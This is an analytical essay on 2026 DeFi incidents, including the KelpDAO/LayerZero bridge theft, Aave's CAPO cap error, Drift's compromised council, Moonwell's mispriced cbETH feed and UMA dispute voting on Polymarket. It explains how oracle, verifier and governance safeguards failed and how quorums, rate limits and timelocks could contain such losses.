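LayerZero (2026) published a full incident report on 18 May. An attacker had altered two RPC nodes that LayerZero ran for its verifier, and these nodes reported a burn on Unichain that never happened. The verifier also used servers run by outside companies, but the attacker flooded these with traffic and made them unavailable. The verifier then relied on the two altered nodes and signed the message. Kelp's setup required no other verifier, so the adapter released 116,500 rsETH. The security firms that investigated attribute the attack to North Korea.

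The report examines the parts of the system separately.

| Part | What happened |
|---|---|
| Signing keys | The attacker did not obtain them |
| The contract's signature check | It correctly accepted a genuine signature |
| Waiting period before signing | It ran as intended, but on invented data |
| Servers that supply the ledger | Two gave false answers and the others were unavailable |
| Number of required verifiers | There was only one, so no other verifier could disagree |

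The waiting period exists because a blockchain sometimes discards its most recent blocks. The wait does not protect against a server that reports a fake transaction, because the server can also report fake later blocks.

The bridge numbers the messages sent on each route. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) found that Unichain's real ledger showed only 307 sent messages when Ethereum accepted number 308. The verifier also signed a second false message, for another 40,000 rsETH, but that transfer failed because Kelp had already frozen the receiving account.

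### Why monitoring showed a healthy system

LayerZero's monitoring raised no alarm. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the attack, the altered nodes gave the verifier the false record but gave correct answers to every other address that queried them, including the service that supplied LayerZero's monitoring tools. The tools therefore had accurate data about Unichain but no information about what the verifier was receiving.

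This selective falsification defeats the most natural way to test a data feed, querying it from somewhere else and seeing whether the answer looks right, because that test shows only what the feed returns to the tester. Sending test queries along the verifier's own path would be better but would still miss a server that falsifies one record and answers everything else correctly.

Checking the specific answer the gate is about to act on is more reliable. The verifier can record the data it intends to sign, and a separate program can fetch the same data through other servers and compare the two. This has to happen before the verifier signs, because one transaction was enough to empty Kelp's adapter. OpenZeppelin also relays SEAL 911's advice to compare answers from several independent gateways and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. LayerZero says it is building an alert for when its verifier's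 data about a chain differs from other observers' data.

A shop could use the same method for refunds by logging the courier record the gate read and fetching it again through a separate account before paying.

### Switching sources during an outage

LayerZero used both its own servers and outside ones for redundancy. Extra servers can keep a service running when some fail, or they can expose a false answer when their replies differ. If the service carries on with whichever servers still respond during an outage, it loses the ability to catch false answers by comparing replies.

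Suppose an attacker has altered two of a verifier's four servers. The table compares a rule that follows the majority of answers received with one that always requires three matching answers.

| Honest servers that respond | Majority of answers received | Three matching answers required |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Refuses, because the answers tie at two each | Refuses |
| One | Signs the false message, by two to one | Refuses |
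| None | Signs the false message, by two to none | Refuses |

Under the majority rule, making an honest server unavailable has much the same effect as corrupting it. An outage that should only have delayed transfers instead causes the system to accept false data. A fixed threshold prevents this because a missing answer never counts as agreement.

As with a quorum of signers, the drawback is more frequent outages, because the failure of any two servers will block every transfer. For a bridge this is usually worth accepting, since the tokens stay locked and the transfer can go through later. The outside servers came under attack about 65 minutes before the release, so failing closed would have delayed Kelp's users by roughly an hour plus however long the attacker kept up the attack.

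Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, grade bridges on this point from 1 to 5. The top grade requires at least three providers that agree on the content of each message, and a verifier that refuses to sign if they disagree or cannot be reached. A bridge that uses several providers but checks only that they are responding gets a 3. That check would have passed both altered nodes. A bridge that silently switches to a backup gets a 2, and LayerZero's arrangement seems closest to this.

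LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement among several sources, with a mix of providers, hosting environments and regions. The mix of providers matters most here, because LayerZero operated both of the altered nodes, and access taken from one of its developers was enough to reach them. The company's first statement had called the nodes independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection.

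### The dispute over the single verifier

A second verifier with its own servers would probably have stopped the theft, because its refusal to sign would have blocked the release. LayerZero and Kelp disagree about why there was only one verifier.

In its first statement, LayerZero said Kelp was responsible because it had kept a single verifier despite advice to use several. The May report adds that Kelp had required two verifiers before reducing the number to one.

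Kelp replies that it used LayerZero's documented default. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* quotes Kelp's claim that LayerZero had "affirmatively confirmed" the setup "as appropriate" when Kelp expanded to other chains. In a later memo, which Unchained summarises, Kelp says the two companies reviewed the configuration in eight meetings over about two and a half years without LayerZero flagging it as a serious risk.

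These accounts conflict over what LayerZero's staff said, and no public record appears to settle it. The claims about the configuration are compatible, since Kelp could have moved from two verifiers to one and ended up with a documented default. Single-verifier setups were common. ForkLog cites an analysis by the data company Dune of about 2,665 applications on LayerZero, of which 47% required one verifier, 45% two and about 5% three or more. OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers while its reference materials included examples with one, so a developer could have followed either.

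LayerZero changed its position on 8 May. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. The company also admitted that it had not monitored what its verifier was securing.

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that requires no other verifier. The company is also changing its default settings to require five verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. It is writing a second version of its verifier software so that two separate programs must agree. The underlying contracts have not changed, so an application can still rely on a single verifier from another company. Kelp has moved its bridge to Chainlink.

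### Checking totals

Each step of the false transfer looked normal on its own. Crowdfund Insider's *KelpDAO Bridge Exploit Analysis* (2026) reports the view of Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, that monitoring tools missed the attack because they examined single transactions. What gave it away was the relationship between the two ledgers. Aave's report states the rule that the bridge should always satisfy:

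rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ rsETH copies on all other chains

The theft cut the adapter's balance from 116,723 rsETH to 223. By 20 April there were 112,204 more copies than locked tokens. An ordinary transfer changes both numbers equally, so before the theft the locked tokens must have exceeded the copies by about 4,300, which means there were roughly 112,400 copies. The false message reported that 116,500 copies had been burned, more than existed on all the other chains combined.

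Even a rough check against the total supply would have caught that, probably with day-old figures. But it would have missed a smaller theft, because a false message reporting a burn of 50,000 tokens would have been consistent with the supply. A contract enforcing Aave's rule would also have allowed a theft of up to 4,300 tokens, worth about $11 million, because the rule would still have held afterwards.

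Matching each release to a particular deposit or burn closes these gaps. *Count of Monte Crypto* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) paired the two sides of more than 10 million transfers across 11 bridges and flagged any in which more came out than went in. The data included 12 major attacks from 2021 to 2023, with claimed losses of $2.6 billion, and the check found every transaction that earlier reports had linked to them. It flagged only 568 others, 24 of which appear to come from unreported attacks. The study covered attacks that used a bridge's normal withdrawal function and left out cases where a thief with a stolen key moved funds directly from a bridge's wallet.

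The rule about totals also depends on outside data. The adapter can read the number of locked tokens from its own ledger, but the number of copies has to come from outside it, separately for each chain the token has reached. If the program checking the rule had obtained Unichain's figures from the same altered nodes, it could have found a matching burn and approved the release.

The figures also have to refer to the same moment. Hypernative (2026) puts the adapter's balance before the theft at 156,874 rsETH, about 40,150 more than Aave does. The difference matches the tokens that entered the adapter after the theft, so Hypernative probably added the stolen amount to a later balance. An automated check that combined figures from different times would raise false alarms or miss a real shortfall.

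Liu and colleagues encountered the data problem themselves when they ran their check live on Wormhole, another bridge. In about nine months, it examined more than 202,000 transactions and raised 103 alerts, all of them false. The alerts came from bugs in the researchers' own code or faults at the RPC services. A person can easily review about one alert per 2,000 transactions. But if the check blocked transfers instead of sending emails, each false alert would delay an honest user.

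They also built a version that does block transfers. A separate program, the reporter, reads the source chain and records each valid deposit on the destination chain. Before paying out, the bridge checks that the reporter has recorded a matching deposit. This took fewer than 40 lines of changes to Wormhole's contract and added about $1 to the cost of a transfer on Ethereum. In a test with the normal signature checks switched off, the bridge completed 97 honest transfers and rejected three fraudulent ones. The design depends on the reporter being able to verify deposits independently. In Kelp's case, the reporter would have needed its own servers and a rule to report nothing if they were unavailable.

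A limit on the rate of withdrawals doesn't depend on the other chain's data at all. Hypernative found that Kelp's adapter had no cap on a single transfer or on a day's total, and that the false transfer was 327 times larger than any it had previously received. Ahmadvand and colleagues express the most that an attacker can take as:

loss ≤ the smaller of *V* and *C*₀ + *r*Δ

In this formula, *V* is the value in the bridge, *C*₀ is the amount that can leave at once, *r* here is the rate at which that allowance refills, and Δ is the time until somebody stops the bridge. With an allowance of $1 million that refills once a day and a stop after one hour, the loss is at most $1.04 million. The actual loss was $292 million. According to Hypernative's figures, Kelp's largest earlier incoming transfer was worth about $0.9 million, so this limit would have let it through, but two such transfers on the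 same day would have exceeded it. A limit ten times higher would still have prevented more than 95% of the loss.

### What verifying the code leaves out

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that the adapter worked as its designers intended. Runtime Verification, a firm that uses mathematical methods to check software, found no bug in the code on the blockchain. The weakness was the setting for the number of required verifiers. That setting was safe only if one outside service signed only true messages, an assumption outside the scope of the code audit. A proof that the adapter released tokens only with the required signatures would have remained correct throughout the theft.

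The firm argues that formal modelling could have exposed the problem if Kelp had modelled the whole system, not just its contracts. The designers would list every party the system trusts, state what the system must guarantee, and work out what happens if each party fails. The model would show that one compromised verifier could empty the adapter, because it can sign any message, one signature is enough for a release, and the amount has no limit. The model would also have included lenders that accepted rsETH without limiting sudden large deposits. Kelp could then have compared the cost of a second verifier with the cost of a cap.

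Runtime Verification sells this kind of work, and it acknowledges that a model does not guarantee safety. A model covers only what its builders thought to include. Two days after the theft, the firm described the failure as a compromised signer and said the money sat "behind a single key". LayerZero's later report showed that the keys were safe and that the false data came from the servers behind the signer. A model that included the possibility of the verifier signing something false, for whatever reason, would have covered both causes. If the model had included only stolen keys, it would have led Kelp to ask for better key protection, which would not have prevented this attack.

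Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 attacks on bridges between 2021 and July 2026 and attribute 88% of the losses since 2023 to how people had set up and run the bridges, rather than to the code. Without Kelp the share is 82%. In 21 of the 29 attacks of this kind, anyone could have found the weakness on the blockchain beforehand, including Kelp's reliance on a single verifier. The researchers built their checks for these weaknesses from the same attacks, so this doesn't show how well the checks would predict new ones. In the other eight cases, which involved relay software, the custody of keys and a hijacked website, they found no trace of the weakness on the blockchain. Outsiders couldn't see LayerZero's rule for switching servers either.

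### Lenders that had accepted rsETH

The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens with Aave, the largest DeFi lender, and borrowed other tokens worth about $193 million. Aave's report says its contracts and price feeds worked as designed. The deposit was genuine rsETH with a reported value of about $221 million. The lending rule had no input that showed whether a bridge had just released the tokens in response to a false message.

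Aave began to freeze rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft, which prevented new loans but did not recover existing ones. Aave's loss then depended on how Kelp would divide the shortfall among holders, which Kelp had not yet decided. If Kelp spread it over all holders of rsETH, each token would lose about 15% of its value and Aave would have $123.7 million of unpaid debt. If Kelp applied it only to the copies on other chains, those copies would lose about 74% and Aave's unpaid debt would be $230.1 million. No data feed could have supplied the correct price before Kelp decided, because the price depended on which holders would bear the loss. Aave warned that the feed might keep reporting the old rate in the meantime.

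The damage spread to people who had never held rsETH. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026) reports that depositors withdrew about $9 billion from Aave, net of new deposits, within two days. On five blockchains, borrowers soon had all the ether that users had deposited with Aave, so the remaining depositors could not withdraw theirs. The shortage also hampered liquidations, because Aave had no ether to give liquidators who seized it as collateral.

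Arbitrum's emergency council froze 30,766 ether that the attacker held on the network. The Block reported that by 9 May a joint recovery fund had raised more than $300 million, including 10,000 ether from LayerZero, half of it as a loan to Aave.

A lender could reduce this risk by limiting how quickly it accepts new collateral of any one kind. An attacker who can deposit only a small amount per hour has to hold the rest of the stolen tokens while others discover the theft. The lender could also refuse new deposits whenever copies of the token outnumber the locked originals. To make that comparison, it would need to read every chain involved through servers that the bridge's verifier does not use.

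## Aave and Drift, 2026: safety limits and approved feeds that people configure

On 10 March 2026, less than six weeks before the KelpDAO theft, a mistake in one of Aave's own safety limits caused about $26 million of liquidations. No attacker was involved. The live data was accurate, but the limit replaced it with a figure about 2.85% too low.

The collateral was wstETH, which, like Kelp's rsETH, represents locked-up ether. Rewards build up inside the token, so its value in ether rises slowly. The rate of increase was 3–5% a year when BGD, a company that wrote software for Aave, proposed the limit. BGD reasoned that a sudden jump in the token's exchange rate would almost certainly be false, and that Aave could safely ignore it. False jumps were a real risk because the holder of a single key could change the rates of some similar tokens at will.

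The limit caps the rate that the lending rule may use:

highest accepted rate = stored rate × (1 + *m* × days since the stored rate's date / 365)

Here *m* is the most the rate could plausibly grow in a year. If the live rate is above the cap, the lending rule uses the cap instead.

### A rate and a date that did not match

The formula works only if the stored rate is the true rate on the stored date. The *Post-Mortem* by Chaos Labs, Aave's risk manager, explains why the two did not match. Chaos Labs' software tried to set the stored rate to about 1.2282, the true rate from seven days earlier, and to set the date to match. But the contract lets the stored rate rise by at most 3% every three days, so it could rise only from 1.1572 to 1.1919. The contract had no such limit on the date, so the software set it to seven days earlier as intended.

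The formula then treated 1.1919 as last week's rate. With the maximum growth of 8.72% a year that Chaos Labs had recommended for wstETH, the cap was:

1.1919 × (1 + 0.0872 × 7/365) = 1.1939

The market rate was about 1.2288, according to Rekt's *Aave*. The gap pushed 34 heavily indebted accounts over their limits, and liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from them.

Chaos Labs said on Aave's forum that nobody had updated the stored rate for more than a year, although BGD had advised updating it every month or two. This had caused no liquidations, because an old rate with an equally old date still gives a usable cap. By the formula, the old pair gave a cap of at least 1.258, which was looser than intended but still above the market rate. The liquidations happened because the date was then updated fully and the rate only partly, which made the cap too low.

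BGD had at first wanted only Aave's token holders to change these settings, because letting anyone else do so would need extra checks. A later proposal, *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, replaced infrequent votes with automated updates. LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, supported it but warned that too tight a cap would undervalue honest users' collateral and limit how much they could borrow. Such undervaluation led to liquidation for users who had already borrowed close to their limit.

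The faulty update was the new software's first. It took effect one block after submission, and nobody reviewed it. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) points out that a trial run on a copy of the ledger would have exposed the error every time. LlamaRisk also asked for the power to co-sign such updates, because outsiders could see the resulting settings but not the code that produced them.

Chaos Labs planned to choose a date that fits whatever rate the contract allows. With a stored rate of 1.1919, a date about 135 days old would have given the intended cap. Chaos Labs also planned to reject any update that puts the cap below the live rate plus a margin for growth. This check depends on the live rate, which the cap exists to guard against, but it fails safely. If somebody has inflated the live rate, the software rejects the update and the old cap stays in force.

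### Who paid

The borrowers lost far less than $26 million, because liquidation also cancelled their debts. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, put the loss at about 512 ether, or roughly $1 million at the time. About three quarters of the loss came from liquidators buying the collateral too cheaply, and the rest was the liquidators' bonus.

TokenLogic, which works for Aave, proposed refunding the affected users in full. Aave had recovered 141.6 ether from a company that assembles blocks, and later got back another 41.6 from one of the traders involved. That left its treasury to pay about 317 ether. One forum member backed the refund but wanted the contractor at fault to repay the treasury, arguing that contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test carefully. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update, but under its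 plan the treasury would still pay the remaining amount.

### Limits have inputs of their own

A safety limit on a data feed is itself a gate. It passes or blocks a reported value after comparing it with other data, which can also be wrong.

| Limit | Accepts a value if | Its own inputs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | It is no higher than a maximum | The maximum, or a stored value, its date and a growth rate | Undervalues honest collateral |
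| Price floor | It is no lower than a minimum | The minimum | Overvalues collateral in a real crash |
| Maximum age | It is recent enough | The report's timestamp, a clock and the permitted age | Rejects a correct price that simply hasn't changed |
| Circuit breaker | It has not moved too far from an earlier value | The earlier value, the period and the permitted change | Blocks a real crash or recovery |

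When a value fails a check, some limits stop the action and others supply a substitute. Aave's cap supplied a substitute, which its lending rule treated like any other rate. A limit that does this should also flag the number as a substitute, so that the gate can respond more cautiously. BGD had suggested a similar response, which was to freeze a market or stop new loans against the token whenever the cap was active.

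### LUNA, May 2022: a floor under a collapsing price

LUNA, a cryptocurrency once worth billions of dollars, lost nearly all its value in May 2022. Chainlink's price feed for LUNA had a minimum of $0.10, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*. On 12 May the feed stopped at $0.107 while the market price kept falling to about $0.01.

Venus, the lender that lost money on the token THE in 2026, kept lending against LUNA at the feed's old price. Venus first said that two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). The deposit was worth $24.6 million at the feed's price but only $2.3 million at 1 cent per LUNA.

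Venus Protocol later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million. It had noticed the problem four hours after the feed stopped and paused the whole service about two hours later. Blizz Finance, a smaller lender, lost more than $8.3 million in the same way and closed down.

Chainlink said the limit had worked automatically and was meant to protect against flash crashes and market manipulation. That protection is sensible because a false price near zero would let liquidators take every borrower's collateral. But a feed that has stopped at its floor shows only that the price is at or below that level, and Venus's lending rule used the floor as the exact price. A lender should treat a value at or near a floor as missing and fail closed.

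A maximum-age check could also have caught the stopped feed if the permitted age had been minutes rather than a day. After the loss, Venus planned to add a fallback feed, alerts for when a feed stops or deviates from the market price, and an automatic pause for any individual market without a fallback feed.

### Accepting a false value or rejecting a true one

Suppose a token trades at $1. A lender lends up to 75% of the collateral's value and allows liquidation once a debt exceeds 80% of that value. The lender's circuit breaker rejects any price more than 10% from the last accepted one and keeps using the old price.

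If a false report prices the token at $2, the breaker rejects the report. Without the breaker, someone with 1,000 tokens could borrow $1,500 against collateral worth $1,000.

Suppose the price really falls by 30%, to 70 cents. The breaker rejects that too. A borrower who owes $750 against 1,000 tokens appears to be at 75%, so nobody can liquidate the loan, although the tokens are worth only $700. New borrowers can still borrow 75 cents against each token that costs 70 cents in the market, which is a milder version of what happened with LUNA. The breaker keeps comparing new prices with $1, so unless someone intervenes, it will reject the true price until the market climbs back to 90 cents.

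Loosening the limit does not remove the problem:

| Permitted change | False report of $2.00 | False report of $1.25 | Real fall to $0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 40% | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 120% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Any limit loose enough to allow the real 30% fall also allows the false 25% rise. Separate limits for rises and falls would sort these three cases correctly. Aave's cap follows that idea by restricting only rises, so it lets false falls through. In the forum discussion of BGD's proposal, the risk firm Gauntlet advised against limiting falls in dollar-linked tokens, because a lender has to be able to liquidate loans if the token really loses its value.

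If the permitted change instead grows by 10 percentage points an hour, the breaker accepts the 30% fall after three hours. It also accepts a false price that somebody sustains for that long.

Whether a breaker is worth having depends on how often each error would occur and what it would cost:

false values blocked per year × loss each would cause > true values blocked per year × loss each block causes

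Suppose a breaker stops one false price every two years that would have cost $5 million, saving an average of $2.5 million a year. If it also blocks true prices during two real crashes a year, it is worth keeping if each block costs $500,000, but not if each costs $1.5 million. That cost depends heavily on how soon somebody notices and overrides the breaker, so a lender with staff on call around the clock can set a tighter limit than one that takes six hours to react.

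After the Aave incident, users asked Chaos Labs for a breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall. Chaos Labs replied that the cap must sometimes push the rate below the live one to reject a manipulated price, and that such a breaker could interfere with this. That objection applies to a breaker that runs all the time, but it is weaker against a check on each new setting before it takes effect.

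### Drift: one council behind every limit

Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, had a lending rule, approved price feeds and withdrawal limits. On 1 April 2026 it lost about $285 million because an attacker gained control of all three. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) bases that figure on the attacker's withdrawals, while a token-by-token list from Drift totals $295.7 million.

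Drift had a five-person council that could add markets, choose price feeds and change risk and withdrawal limits, and any two members could approve a change. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the attackers spent months posing as a trading firm, meeting Drift's staff at conferences and depositing more than $1 million of their own money. They then deceived two council members into approving a transfer of administrative control. Drift's investigators attribute the attack to a North Korean group.

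With that control, the attacker made Drift accept a manufactured token as collateral, priced by a feed the attacker also controlled. Drift's withdrawal limits could have contained the loss, but the attacker was able to relax those too. Every safeguard that might have countered the false price depended on the same two approvals.

The council members' keys were safe and their signatures were genuine, but the two who signed did not understand what they were approving.

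Two missing time limits made the deception much more damaging. On 27 March, five days before the theft, Drift moved to a new council arrangement in which changes took effect at once. TRM Labs says this removed the delay that would have let someone notice and intervene. It treats that change and the deceived signers as the critical failures, and the manufactured token as only one component.

The approvals also had no expiry date. A signed transaction on Solana normally lapses within about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce lets people sign now and submit later, with no deadline. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that in November Solana developers proposed switching the feature off in 2027. Exchanges and custodians that sign transactions on offline machines would then have to change how they work.

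### Waiting periods and separation of duties

A waiting period, or timelock, makes an approved change public and holds it back for a fixed time. It gives people a chance to cancel a bad change, so it has to be longer than their whole response:

waiting period > time to notice + time to investigate + time to cancel

A waiting period only postpones a loss unless somebody checks pending changes. If somebody checks once a day, needs six hours to investigate and needs another two to gather the people who can cancel, it could take up to 32 hours to stop a bad change. A 24-hour wait could therefore be too short, while 48 hours would leave a margin. Crowell & Moring suggest 24, 48 or 72 hours for major actions.

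Separation of duties means dividing powers so that no person or group can complete a harmful action alone. Drift could have required one group to approve new collateral, another to approve its price feed, and a third to approve the limits on borrowing and withdrawals. The attacker would then have had to deceive all three.

For illustration, suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving any one council member, independently of the others.

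| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker gets them |
|---|---|
| Two of five | 26% |
| Three of five | 6% |
| Two of five, in each of two separate councils | 7% |
| Two of five, in each of three separate councils | 2% |

In practice, approvals are not fully independent, because a misleading request that convinces one member will probably convince a second who sees the same description on the same screen. Drift's new rules address this by having signers use dedicated devices and check each transaction's contents outside the main signing software. Drift (2026) also made waiting periods and alerts a condition of reopening.

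A shop that uses an AI agent for refunds needs to divide permissions in the same way. The employee who can approve a courier as a data source should not also be able to raise the refund limit, and the agent should not be able to do either.

### Moonwell: a wrong price that passed every review

Moonwell did have a waiting period, a public vote and several reviews of its code. On 15 February 2026 it still put a faulty price feed into service. The token was cbETH, which, like wstETH, represents ether that earns rewards. Each cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so its dollar price should have been:

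price of cbETH = 1.12 × price of ether

The new configuration left out the multiplication, so Moonwell valued cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Automated liquidators seized 1,096 cbETH for almost nothing, and other users borrowed cbETH at the false price. Rekt's *Moonwell* puts the unpaid debt at $1.78 million. MEXC (2026) reports that 181 borrowers separately lost about $2.68 million, and that Moonwell proposed to pay them about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months.

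The incident attracted attention because the code change listed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* blames the model in its title, and Rekt also concludes that the AI made the error. The evidence for this is thin, because the contributions that Rekt attributes to Claude are small fixes to validation and testing and don't include the missing multiplication. One of those fixes tested whether the price was above zero, a test that a price of $1.12 would pass.

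Copilot, an AI coding tool, commented on the change before human reviewers approved it, and 99.1% of the votes cast by token holders were in favour. Rekt does not report what the human reviewers checked, but neither they nor the AI tools caught the error, and no test compared the new price with the market price. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later criticised Moonwell's testing instead, saying a senior developer could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had reason to test more carefully, since another wrong price had cost it about $3.7 million three months earlier.

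The most useful test would have been to compare the price just before and just after the configuration change. The change should not affect the price of an existing asset, so this check can be much stricter than a circuit breaker, which must allow for real market movements. A tolerance of 1% would have stopped both Moonwell's 99.9% error and Aave's 2.85% error. The check would not work for a newly listed token, like the one at Drift, because there is no earlier price to compare. A lender can give such a token a low dollar cap at first and raise the cap slowly.

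Moonwell's waiting period made the damage worse. The protocol's risk manager spotted the error and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH within four minutes, which stopped people from borrowing it cheaply. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime. Rekt says a waiting period also kept Blizz from reacting to the LUNA collapse in time.

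Lenders can avoid part of this conflict by letting changes that reduce risk take effect at once and delaying those that increase it. Lowering a borrowing limit clearly reduces risk, but correcting a price can increase it. Raising the value of cbETH from $1.12 to $2,200 also raises what people can borrow against it, and an attacker who could do that instantly would have much the same power as the one at Drift. A safer emergency power is to pause both borrowing and liquidations in a single market, which would have protected Moonwell's borrowers without letting anybody set a price. The pause should expire after a few hours unless a second group renews it, because a pause during a real crash leaves the lender with loans it cannot collect.

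## Polymarket and UMA: facts settled by a challenge period and a vote

Price checks don't help a gate that depends on whether a supplier delivered a shipment or a customer signed a contract, because no market produces such facts. The developer guide from Sui, a blockchain project, explains that no price feed reports whether a team won or an event occurred, so somebody has to supply the answer.

The usual design for this is an optimistic oracle. Somebody posts an answer with a deposit, called a bond. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can challenge it within a set time by posting their own bond. If nobody challenges it, the software accepts the answer as true. Otherwise, a higher authority decides, and the winner receives part of the loser's bond.

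Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, settles most of its questions this way, using an optimistic oracle called UMA. The higher authority is a vote by holders of UMA's token. For short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, Polymarket instead uses a time-weighted average price from Chainlink, with no challenges or votes.

### How a bet settles

A Polymarket bet is a share that pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses. Each market has written rules that name a deadline and a source for the answer. Suppose people have bet on whether two companies will sign a merger agreement by 30 June. According to Polymarket's current documentation, the market would settle in these steps:

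| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Somebody proposes "yes" and posts a bond, typically $750 | After the outcome is known |
| Challenge period | Anyone may dispute the answer by posting an equal bond | 2 hours |
| Second proposal | If there is a dispute, somebody proposes an answer again, and anyone may dispute that too | 2 hours |
| Debate | After a second dispute, people post evidence on a public Discord server | 24–48 hours |
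| Vote | UMA holders decide | About 48 hours |

An undisputed answer is settled in about two hours, and one that goes to a vote in four to six days. Voters can also decide that the proposal came too early. Rarely, they decide that neither answer fits, and every share then pays 50 cents.

To vote, holders must stake (lock up) their tokens, and each staked token carries one vote. Holders vote in secret for 24 hours and then have 24 hours to reveal their votes. An answer wins if it receives votes from at least 65% of all staked tokens. If no answer reaches that share, or if holders vote with fewer than 5 million tokens, the question moves to the next round. Voters who miss a vote or side with the minority lose about 0.1% of their stake to the majority, according to UMA's *FAQs*.

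UMA says that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote, so most of the protection comes from people who check proposals and might challenge them. A challenger who wins gains half the other side's bond, or $375, and one who loses forfeits $750. If *q* is the chance that the voters will agree with the challenger, a challenge pays on average only if:

375*q* > 750(1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/3

A person with no bet on the market should therefore challenge a doubtful answer only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. People with large bets have much more reason to challenge, but they must notice the proposal within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which discusses a baseball market that settled wrongly, notes that the system relies on somebody being available to dispute a bad proposal.

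### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, UMA holders voted to settle a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal proposed by Donald Trump. People had spent about $7 million on the market, which settled as "yes" even though there was no agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that a single large holder of UMA cast enough votes to sway the result.

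Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too early and against its users' expectations. But it stood by the voting process, refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure, and promised clearer rules. In another case, it announced that it believed UMA had got the answer wrong and then refunded traders, according to Devor (2026) in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*.

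UMA has since introduced a managed version of its oracle. OpenZeppelin (2025) audited it that August and later audited a contract built on it. The operator can set the bond and challenge period for each question within a range, and only an approved party can finalise an undisputed answer. A larger bond would suit a market with large bets. Disputes still go to the token vote, which is the step that failed in the minerals market.

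Voting power remains concentrated. Outlook Money reports that nine wallets cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. If nine holders with half of the staked tokens acted together, they could not reach the 65% needed to impose an answer, but they could block any other answer. There is no evidence that these nine act together.

Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a *Wall Street Journal* analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had a direct stake in about one dispute in five. Devor, writing for *Barron's*, found a much higher rate, with voters holding active bets in 36 of 50 randomly chosen disputes. In all 36, they voted the way they had bet. The rates may differ because the two newspapers matched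 wallets to accounts differently.

Matching votes and bets do not prove dishonesty, since a person who sincerely believes the answer is "yes" may well bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that these votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket argued that penalties give voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable answer. That argument is weak at current rates, because a voter with $1 million of staked tokens loses about $1,000 for a wrong vote, and a bet of a few thousand dollars can easily outweigh that.

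### The cost of corrupting a vote

UMA's stronger argument concerns the value of the token. Stakers must wait a week to withdraw. If a vote produced an obviously false answer, people would lose confidence in UMA, and the price of the token would fall before the culprits could sell. The condition is the same as for a price feed, as at Tectonic: corrupting the answer must cost more than the false answer pays. For a vote, the cost is roughly:

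cost = value of the tokens needed × share of that value lost afterwards

In May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, by Devor's figures. UMA's FAQs say corrupting the vote would take 65% of all tokens, or about $30 million worth at that price. Elsewhere the FAQs give the threshold as 65% of *staked* tokens, which could be considerably fewer. Buying that many tokens would push up their price, but existing holders could use the tokens they already have.

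Much larger sums now depend on the vote. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a single disputed market more than seven times as large as the value of all UMA tokens. The comparison overstates the danger if the $345 million is trading volume, because volume counts a share again each time somebody resells it. A dishonest voter's gain is also limited to what other people have staked on the opposite answer.

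On the other hand, the same voters decide many markets. In April 2026 they settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Outlook Money. That is an average of about 15 contracts per two-day round. A group that controlled one round could profit from every contract in it, so the cost of corruption has to stay above the combined gain as the token's price changes. UMA's token has lost 98% of its value since its 2021 peak, while the number of disputes has risen.

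### Ambiguous questions

The cost also depends on how easily people can tell that an answer is false. Suppose corrupting a vote takes tokens worth $20 million.

| How the answer looks to outsiders | Fall in the token's price | Cost to the voters who corrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly false | 90% | $18 million |
| Probably false | 50% | $10 million |
| Open to argument | 5% | $1 million |

If reasonable people disagree about the right answer, a self-interested vote looks much like an honest one, so the token may not lose much value. Ambiguity can therefore remove most of the protection even if the number of tokens and the voting rules stay the same. It also discourages challenges, because fewer people can be two-thirds sure of winning.

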